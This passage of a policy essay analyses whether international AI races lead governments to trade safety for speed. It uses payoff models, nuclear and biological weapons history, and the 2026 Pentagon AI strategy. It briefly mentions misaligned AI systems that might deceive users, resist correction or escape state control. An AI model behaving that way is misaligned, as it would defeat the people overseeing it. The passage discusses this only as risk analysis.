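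Governments may still give up safety for economic reasons alone. Suppose two allied countries each host half of an AI industry worth $100 billion a year. Loosening its safety rules costs a country $10 billion a year in expected harm. If only one country loosens its rules, it attracts $20 billion of business from the other. The table shows the result for one country, in billions of dollars.

| This country's rules | Ally keeps strict rules | Ally loosens its rules |
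|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 30 |
| Loose | 60 | 40 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 40 instead of 50, even if neither fears the other. A country with a large market can resist the pressure by applying its rules to every system sold there, wherever the developer is based. Companies can more easily escape rules about how they develop systems in private by moving abroad.

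American politicians and companies often cite rivalry with China alongside this economic argument. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Lobbyists used the same argument to support a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by US states.

### Staying ahead in order to slow down

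Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants American companies to slow down but stay ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much time as they are ahead. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, he says a Chinese lead would be a grave danger for the United States and the world. He says projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

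On this view, American companies can use their lead to work on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead is only six to nine months, so part of his answer is to lengthen it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling. Chhabra (2025) had made a similar case to the Senate, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States could control.

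American companies may be able to slow down by more than their lead without being overtaken. If Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models through distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too. It is hard to know by how much, since Baker believes that China's researchers would produce very capable models without distillation.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He wants to know which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while expecting it to remain an obedient tool of the Chinese state. Amodei could reply that he mentions both dangers because he expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI as well as to threaten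 other countries with it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* is harsher and accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

### Speed as a source of stability

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, because governments would know that something powerful was coming but not how close their rivals were to it. She compares this to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period. Once governments had AGI, they could use it to predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and might misjudge each other less often.

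Kreps assumes that governments can tell roughly how advanced each other's AI is from published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make developers more secretive. In that case, moving faster would shorten the uncertain period but leave states less sure of each other's progress during it. Kreps admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open and its rival is not. She suggests becoming more open in small steps, through hardware audits and tracking of computing power, and thinks even rivals would want to avoid a catastrophic misunderstanding.

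Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies to cut corners. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change.

The two also disagree about timing. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, and on that forecast hurrying could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period is nearly over and there is little to gain from hurrying.

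### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the main case for racing is self-defeating even if its assumptions are accepted. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. On these assumptions, neither the United States nor China could tolerate the other building it first, and China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the system was finished.

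The leader would be safe from attack if its rival didn't understand the stakes, but Katzke and Futerman assume it does. Secrecy would also protect the leader, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival might hold off attacking if it still expected to win, but then the race must be close and the leader can't be sure of winning.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power at home, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it had raced to protect it.

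Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. They think inspectors could assure each state that the other was holding back, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian uses of AI. But in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

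Supporters of racing could also avoid the trap by claiming that AI offers a smaller advantage. If a lead is useful but not decisive, a rival has less reason to attack, but the leader also has less reason to take risks with safety. Beall (2025) drew this distinction in testimony to Congress, arguing that America could win the commercial race with China but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived".

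### Whether restraint can persuade a rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, then change the payoffs to reflect their objections. The table shows one country's payoffs, which are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| This country | Rival | Case for racing | With the risks of a race | With a less decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
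| Races | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A race between the two countries is less attractive because it leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and can also use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that better technical research would not by itself stop someone from misusing AGI or a losing state from starting a war.

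They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy under the final payoffs. But a country still does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival holds back, so any chance that the rival will race favours racing. Their case for restraint therefore also requires that holding back make the rival less likely to race.

Suppose the rival races with probability *a* if this country holds back, and with probability *b* if it doesn't. With the final payoffs, holding back is better if

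*3(1 − a) > 3(1 − b) + b*

or *a < 2b/3*. Restraint has to make the rival more than a third less likely to race. If *b* is 80%, for example, *a* has to be below 53%. With the payoffs in the original case for racing, *a* would have to be below 20%.

Holding back would not stop China from racing if China will race whatever the United States does, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no government can be certain of that. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain. A government that holds back can also offer agreements with inspections or threaten to sabotage a rival's project, though such threats could lead to war.

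### How talk of a race can start one

Governments act on what they believe they would gain from being first and on what they expect their rivals to do. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that a state might attack because it feared a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if this was technically impossible.

Beliefs can start a race in the same way. In the last example, a government should hold back if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival would race anyway. If speeches about a race persuade it that the chance is 60%, it should race, even though the rival has done nothing new. The rival then sees it accelerate and has more reason to do the same. Arbel and Tokson call the idea of an AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires.

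Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were among those who argued in 2018 that competitors in an AI race would give up safety for speed. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support for the claim that China was racing to AGI, either in China's public statements or in the public evidence about its investment and resources. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who report this finding, add that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved between countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh also warned that talk of a race creates mistrust, which makes cooperation harder even if it doesn't lead the other country to race.

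His evidence is from 2025, and a secret project would not appear in it. Chinese companies were still letting anyone download their leading models in October 2026, which would be strange in a race for military dominance. But Chhabra points out that China's Politburo has held a session on AI strategy and that Xi Jinping considers the technology strategically important. China could be trying to lead the industry without racing to AGI, though American officials may not distinguish between the two.

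Companies have a commercial reason to talk about a race between countries, because doing so helps them argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Falling behind may still be dangerous, but governments that rely on companies to explain the benefits of being first should expect them to exaggerate.

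A rival state can see even a proposal to slow down as part of a race. Amodei's essay proposed that American companies take more time and that Washington keep advanced chips from China. Stan reported that Beijing called the plan a Cold War script. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could tempt China to act before the lead became permanent. Chip restrictions may therefore give American companies more time for safety while making China less willing to slow down with them.

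## What governments risked in the nuclear and biological weapons races

In the nuclear and biological weapons races of the twentieth century, governments controlled the dangerous technology themselves, so their decisions can help test whether rivalry makes a state put its own people at risk. But a government that took such a risk during a race may have done so for other reasons, such as misjudging the danger or knowing that it could hide the harm.

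### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, American physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer were studying how an atomic explosion might set off a larger one by fusion, the joining of light atoms. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a bomb's heat might also start fusion in nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If each reaction released enough heat to start others, the reaction would spread around the world. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this. In the race models' terms, Compton put enmity below 1, since he thought a German victory less bad than the end of humanity.

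The physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced them that the fire could not spread. The reaction continues only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, they assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than seemed likely, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. But they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1979, physicists at the Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

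Nobody had that assurance in 1945. Ord objects that wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the calculations, and that the physicists wanted their country to have the bomb, which may have affected their judgement. He thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and he doubts that it was. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They made this error despite having spent longer on their calculation and knowing more about fusion than the physicists of 1942.

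Suppose there was a 1% chance that the wartime physicists had made a serious mistake, and that a mistake would have meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere. The second number is only an illustration. The overall risk would then have been 1 in 100,000. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths would have been 23,000, including about 1,400 Americans. A government that counted only American lives could have justified the test if it expected to save more than 1,400 of them. The battle for Okinawa that spring had killed about 12,000 Americans. A planner who counted everyone would have wanted a larger benefit, and would also have counted the people the bomb would kill in Japan. Anyone who gave weight to future generations would have needed a much stronger reason to run the test.

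Emery-Xu and colleagues present the decision to test as a case of a race overriding safety, and attribute it partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Ord's account supports the narrower claim that the war's main effect was to keep the question among a handful of people. The physicists did do the calculation, and Teller himself accepted the result. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and that a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. Neither would have required many physicists, so haste is a weak explanation for omitting these checks.

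German officials also heard that nuclear research might cause a catastrophe. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. But Hitler already saw little value in nuclear research, so Speer's account is weak evidence that the danger held him back.

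### A rival that had dropped out

The British bomb programme began in 1940 with a memorandum by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. They argued that no shelter could protect people from a German atomic bomb and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. Their fear was reasonable. A German chemist had discovered nuclear fission, the German war office had begun a secret project in 1939, and Germany later spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

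According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The British knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans did not accept what the British told them (Federation of American Scientists, 1994). Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence describes a belief, which lasted until 1944, that Germany was well ahead. That November, an American mission following the Allied armies found documents in Strasbourg that its chief scientist called irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons (Quinn, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, 2014).

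The first American test was still eight months away. The project did not slow down, even when Germany surrendered in May 1945, which suggests that fear of a German bomb was not the only reason for hurrying. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, later testified that the secretary of war had told him to save every day he could. Anyone on the project who saw something that might delay the bomb by a day had to telephone Groves directly.

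The physicist Joseph Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, says he left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because the German threat was over. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that his departure was more complicated than the usual story. Rotblat's report of why others stayed is still useful. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Other colleagues hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

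A rivalry with the Soviet Union had also begun. Rotblat recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory, published four decades later, but other evidence shows that Allied leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed making the Soviets partners in the project to avoid an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill blocked the plan because he distrusted the Soviets. Ord thinks sharing would have had little downside, since Soviet spies were already passing on the most important secrets.

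The German threat therefore explains the start of the programme much better than it explains the decision to go ahead with the test. The Soviet Union and the war with Japan both gave the government reasons to continue. So did the $1.8 billion it had spent in three years, because few officials would want to abandon such a project just before finding out whether it worked.

### Fallout on New Mexico

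The first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. By then its planners knew that radioactive dust, called fallout, was a danger. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* notes that the physicist Joseph Hirschfelder first raised fallout as a possible real problem only six months before the test. He and a colleague later warned of a "definite danger" that dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2024).

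Groves cared most about secrecy, but he also feared lawsuits. According to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, this fear is why Army intelligence agents mapped where everyone lived within 40 miles of the test site. Soldiers stood ready with tents and vehicles to move several hundred people, and officials prepared a press release that would blame gas shells in an exploding ammunition dump. Oppenheimer approved a rule to begin evacuation when people's total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgen, at a time when the daily limit was 0.1 roentgen.

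The Trinity explosion left fairly high radioactivity over an area about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide, but nobody was evacuated. The planners had overlooked some households, including the Ratliffs, who lived near a canyon with high radiation, and they didn't notice that girls at a nearby camp had received dangerous levels of fallout. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that Trinity caused 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, and 0.3% of all their cancers. Congress left these people out of a 1990 compensation law and didn't include them until 2025.

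Since the victims were Americans, disregard for foreigners cannot explain the government's choices. Rivalry may have influenced the date of the Trinity test. Wind and rain affect where fallout lands, and forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July, but the planners kept to the 16th because the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill was about to start. According to the Nuclear Museum, Truman had already delayed the conference until he could know the test's result. Nobody can say whether waiting two days would have sent the fallout somewhere less harmful.

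Secrecy probably mattered more, because it weakened the accountability that is supposed to make governments careful. The families downwind of the Trinity test did not know what had happened to them, so they could not hold officials to account. Liability still had some effect on a government, as well as on firms, since the monitoring and the evacuation plan existed largely because Groves feared the courts.

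### Plutonium, speed and storage time

Making plutonium for bombs released radioactivity year after year. At Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid. This released iodine-131, which settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid glands of children who drink it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the share left after *t* days of storage is

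*(1/2)^(t/8)*

In 1945, Hanford's managers stored fuel only briefly before dissolving it. Storing it for 40 more days would have removed 97% of the iodine. This would have delayed the first plutonium by 40 days, but the plant could then have produced it at the same rate. Hanford released about 700,000 curies of iodine-131 in its early years, most of it in 1945, compared with about 15 curies from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

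Releases fell steeply after the war, partly because the plant stored its fuel for longer. The drop is consistent with wartime pressure having caused the haste, but engineers had also learned more about iodine and the plant was making less plutonium.

In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Hanford deliberately dissolved fuel after only 16 days of cooling instead of the usual 90 or more. By the formula, this fuel contained about 600 times as much iodine-131 as usual. The experiment, known as the Green Run, released roughly 8,000 curies so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The people downwind learned of it only in 1986. Epidemiologists later studied 3,440 people who had been children near Hanford and found no more thyroid disease among those with higher doses. The harm may therefore have been small, but officials did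 not know that when they took the risk.

The Soviet Union was behind and in even more of a hurry. From 1949 its Mayak plant in the Urals poured radioactive waste into the Techa River. About 28,000 people lived in villages downstream, and many of them drank the water. In 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of stored waste and the tank exploded. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people away, but the government did not admit to the explosion until 1989.

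Castle Bravo, the test whose yield was misjudged, harmed mostly foreigners. The United States had moved its largest nuclear tests to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, far from its own cities. The fallout reached islanders, American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The table compares rough average doses from the test with those in the village nearest to Mayak. People receive about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources, and a sudden dose of around 4,000 millisieverts kills about half of those who go untreated.

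| Place | People | Dose in millisieverts |
|---|---|---|
| Rongelap, 1954 | 64 islanders | 1,750 |
| Rongerik, 1954 | 28 American servicemen | 780 |
| Utirik, 1954 | About 160 islanders | 140 |
| Metlino, on the Techa | About 1,200 villagers | 1,400 over several years, by early estimates |

The United States evacuated its servicemen the day after the explosion and the people of Rongelap about a day later. Rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had tested its own thermonuclear device the previous August, set the pace of testing. The choice of site fits the claim that states give less weight to harm abroad, but the size of the disaster came from a scientific mistake.

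Commercial nuclear power stations in the United States faced more outside supervision than the government's weapons plants. From 1954, their operators needed a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also made the country's bombs. Congress moved licensing to a separate agency in 1974, partly because the commission was promoting the industry it was supposed to regulate. The government's plutonium plants needed no such licence. Congress created an independent safety board for them only in 1988, and the board could recommend changes but not order them.

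For more than 30 years, the government was stricter with firms than with itself. Military urgency helped to justify this, but a state can also neglect safety when it isn't in a race. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 belonged to the Soviet state and produced electricity, and secrecy and weak outside supervision were enough to make it dangerous.

### Who could fire the weapons

Once both superpowers had large arsenals, each had to decide how easily its forces could use them. Requiring the president's approval reduced the risk that officers would start a war by mistake, but it could leave the weapons useless if an attack killed the president or cut communications.

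*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might then cause a nuclear war. The paper argues that he wanted to improve America's chances of winning a war rather than to deter an invasion, since he kept the decision secret. Soviet planners may have suspected the arrangement anyway, but Eisenhower could not rely on that.

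Eisenhower's delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons is the clearest case of rivalry making a government accept danger to its own people. He understood the danger, which would have fallen on Americans and Soviets as well as on the countries between them. Without an enemy, he would have had no reason to delegate. His decision also fits the model in which a state takes a shared risk because losing to its rival looks nearly as bad as the shared disaster.

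The same government later accepted a restriction in the form of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a warhead without a secret code. Their disadvantage is that the code might not arrive in time. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which sat on allied bases where only a few American guards kept foreign forces from taking them. The locks helped protect American control of these weapons with little loss of readiness. Missile submarines, which might lose contact with Washington, went without comparable locks for decades. Rivalry gave the armed forces a strong argument against any precaution that might stop a weapon from firing when ordered, though it did not prevent precautions in general.

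The United States and the Soviet Union kept missiles ready to launch quickly, which left little time to check a warning. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of one. A few more minutes of checking can reveal a false alarm, but a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason not to wait.

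### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then broke it. Infection Control Today describes a Soviet programme that continued and grew in secret for decades, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American one in 1969. Some of the work took place in closed cities that did not appear on most maps.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), the fullest investigation of the leak, identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead date the leak to 1982 and put the deaths at over 100.

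Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Meselson and colleagues had to reconstruct the outbreak from interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list that the Russian government used to compensate families. They mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April, and 60 were in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. Five patients who usually lived and worked outside the strip had attended military classes inside it that week, starting on 2 April. In the period before people began to fall ill, the wind blew steadily along this line only on that day.

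Between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of anthrax escaped. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown toward the city. That estimate seems too high for a leak of this size. About 2% of the workers in the worst-affected part of a ceramics factory fell ill. A narrow plume could not have caused that rate across the whole city, but even if it had, there would have been 24,000 cases. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and a leak of a germ that does could have spread much further.

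The United States had ended its biological weapons programme, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said their fear of the Americans catching up had encouraged them to favour performance over safety. A closed programme looks much like a hidden one, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspections. American restraint therefore did not reassure the Soviets, and Soviet secrecy would have made it equally hard for them to reassure anyone else.

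Fear of the Americans helps explain why the laboratory was making anthrax weapons inside a large city, and why the government falsely blamed meat instead of issuing a warning that could have helped doctors treat the victims. It can't by itself explain the forgotten filter, since careless maintenance also happens in civilian factories.

### When states held back

Caution sometimes outweighs rivalry, as it did when Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His government had several selfish reasons. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and they added little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. They are also cheap, so American research might have taught poorer countries how to threaten the United States. The public was already uneasy about the Army's chemical and biological work after thousands of sheep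 died near a testing ground in Utah in 1968. Nerve gas almost certainly killed them, but few people distinguished between the chemical and biological programmes.

In the race models, the biological weapons race is a contest with a small prize. Being second would not have left the United States much worse off, so it could stop even without knowing what the Soviets would do.

By 1963, fallout from nuclear tests was reaching people everywhere, and American parents were reading about radioactive strontium in their children's teeth. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need.

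The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The signatories could remove a harm to bystanders while giving up little militarily, which made the treaty easier to reach than a ban on new weapons would have been.

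Later agreements limited weapons that the superpowers valued more. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Satellite images did not show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries kept adding warheads. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and allowed each other's inspectors to visit their bases. The table compares these cases.

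| Decision | Military value given up | Could cheating be seen? | Public alarm | Did the rival follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the American biological programme, 1969 | Low | Hardly | Moderate | No |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Low, with underground tests allowed | Yes | High | Yes |
| Limits on missile defences and launchers, 1972 | Moderate | Yes, by satellite | Low | Yes |
| Removal of medium-range missiles, 1987 | Fairly high | Yes, with inspectors | High in Europe | Yes |

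Being able to monitor the other side mattered most when the weapon was valuable. A state could give up a weapon it hardly needed without any inspections, though its rival might not do the same. Public alarm helped bring about the test ban, but it was not essential to the 1972 agreements, which suited both governments because unlimited competition was expensive and would have made neither safer. American and Chinese officials discussing limits on AI face a harder problem, because both countries value the technology and violations may be difficult to detect.

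Governments could also abandon restraint when circumstances changed. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, mainly to build defences against smaller countries. In 2019 it withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The weapons races did not cause a global disaster, but this says less about the risk than it seems to. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 77 years without one is

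*(1 − p)^77*

With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of the peaceful outcome is 93%, and with a risk of 1% a year it is still 46%. The risk would have to be almost 4% a year for that chance to fall to one in 20. The record therefore doesn't show whether governments managed the danger well or were fairly lucky. It is even less informative about extinction, because nobody would be left to study it.

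The known cases are also a biased sample. Historians know about the Green Run and Sverdlovsk because officials released documents or governments fell, and other accidents may still be secret. Cases of restraint may be missing too, because decisions to cancel a dangerous test or weapon leave fewer records than explosions do.

The history also doesn't allow a direct comparison with firms, because no private company ever owned a nuclear arsenal. It is unknown whether a company would have stored Hanford's fuel for longer or locked its warheads sooner. The contrast with civilian reactors suggests that outside supervision matters, but power companies, unlike governments, were not trying to defeat an enemy.

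Comparisons within one government are more useful, because the officials and technology stay roughly the same while the pressure changes. Hanford's releases fell when the war ended, and the plant deliberately allowed another large release once the Soviet Union had the bomb. But the Manhattan Project did not slow down when its first rival dropped out. Rivalry could make a government less careful, but once a large secret programme had money, staff and other uses for its weapon, removing the original rival was not enough to stop it.

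## How rivalry enters government decisions about AI

Governments publish much more of their reasoning about AI, in strategies, orders and laws, than they did about the weapons races. Historians had to wait decades to learn what governments had risked in those races. The AI documents show which reasons officials are willing to give in public, but not whether they had other reasons or whether anybody carried out their orders.

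### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy as a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that speed therefore wins. He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' model make the same trade-off when they lower their safety level to go faster.

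Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean making a system pursue the goals people intend, and a badly misaligned system might deceive its users or resist correction. But his remark comes in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant something milder, such as software that doesn't quite suit its task. Officials could read the sentence as an instruction to tolerate awkward tools or as permission to use AI they can't fully control.

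On either reading, a single ranking of the two risks can't be right for every system. Suppose a two-month test would lower the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. If the failure would cost $100 million, the test saves $1 million on average, which may be less than the value of using the system for those two months. If the failure would cost $1 trillion, the test saves $10 billion on average. Hegseth's strategy covers very different systems. One of its seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to the department's three million staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

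Several of his orders turn the preference for speed into practice:

- The department should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion in choosing which models to buy.
- Officials should eliminate "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. The areas he lists include testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network.
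- A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by statute.
- The department's AI office ranks a wide group of AI projects by speed and impact.

The ranking has no separate measure of safety, so a manager who takes an extra month to test a system may fall behind a colleague who doesn't, even if no foreign rival is close. In addition to the race between states, Hegseth wants competition between small teams, which he thinks made the American AI industry successful.

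The memorandum mentions adversaries but names no country. The White House had been more explicit in July 2025, when it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) explains that the administration then saw AI as a race primarily with China and expected to win it through a hands-off policy toward companies. The plan called for removing unnecessary regulatory barriers. It also proposed research on controlling AI systems and government testing of the most capable models for threats to national security, so the White House evidently thought that some kinds of safety would help the United States compete.

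### What happened to testing

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January memorandum, argues that the memorandum turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. This fairly describes the board's powers, but public evidence is less clear about what the board has actually waived.

The board can't waive the duties set by the defence law that Congress passed in December 2025. As *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) notes, that law requires a department-wide policy on AI security and a team to set standards and testing procedures for AI models. The board could presumably waive parts of the department's own testing manual, which tells evaluators to test a system on data that the contractor did not use to train it. Without that rule, a system might do well in tests on familiar examples and then fail on new ones.

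The 30-day target also conflicts with how the armed services work. According to Courtney, their security approvals routinely take three to six months or longer, and the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. One service could save time by accepting another's approval, but CSET's *Outpaced* finds that this practice has fallen short of its promise.

In at least one prominent case, the department seems to have missed its target date instead of dropping the tests, even though its leader had called testing barriers "operational risks" and promised to remove them. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth promised in January to add Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to GenAI.mil later that month. Grok arrived on 31 August, the same day as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini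 in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) says ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing. However, security testing mainly checks whether an outsider could steal data or break in, so it is weaker evidence that anybody examined how the models would behave in a crisis.

Scrutiny can also weaken without a waiver. On 1 May the department increased the number of AI companies allowed on its most classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, find that the department did not expand its evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match. If the same evaluators had to check models from eight companies instead of one, each company's models would get, on average, an eighth of their time.

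The Pentagon's Responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in October by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found problems with staffing and coordination. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit on the blog Bot Mutiny, adds that 29 of the programme's 64 tasks were incomplete in April and that its coordinating council had not met from late 2024 to August 2025.

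The lapse began more than a year before the January strategy, so the strategy can't have caused it. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Ordinary neglect and reorganisation explain the vacancies better than a deliberate choice of speed over safety, because hiring seven people would not have delayed the release of a model. The department has agreed with the auditors' recommendations to address its staffing needs and give the council a charter.

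Kane and Chaudhry also object that hurried testing may not even help in a race. They argue that military competition depends on how widely a force can use a technology, and that soldiers will avoid a system whose failures nobody has mapped. Soldiers may also trust such a system too much, because AI models produce confident-sounding recommendations with exact coordinates. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. One officer reviewing them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers presumably shared the work, but a flaw could still have affected many strikes before anybody noticed a pattern.

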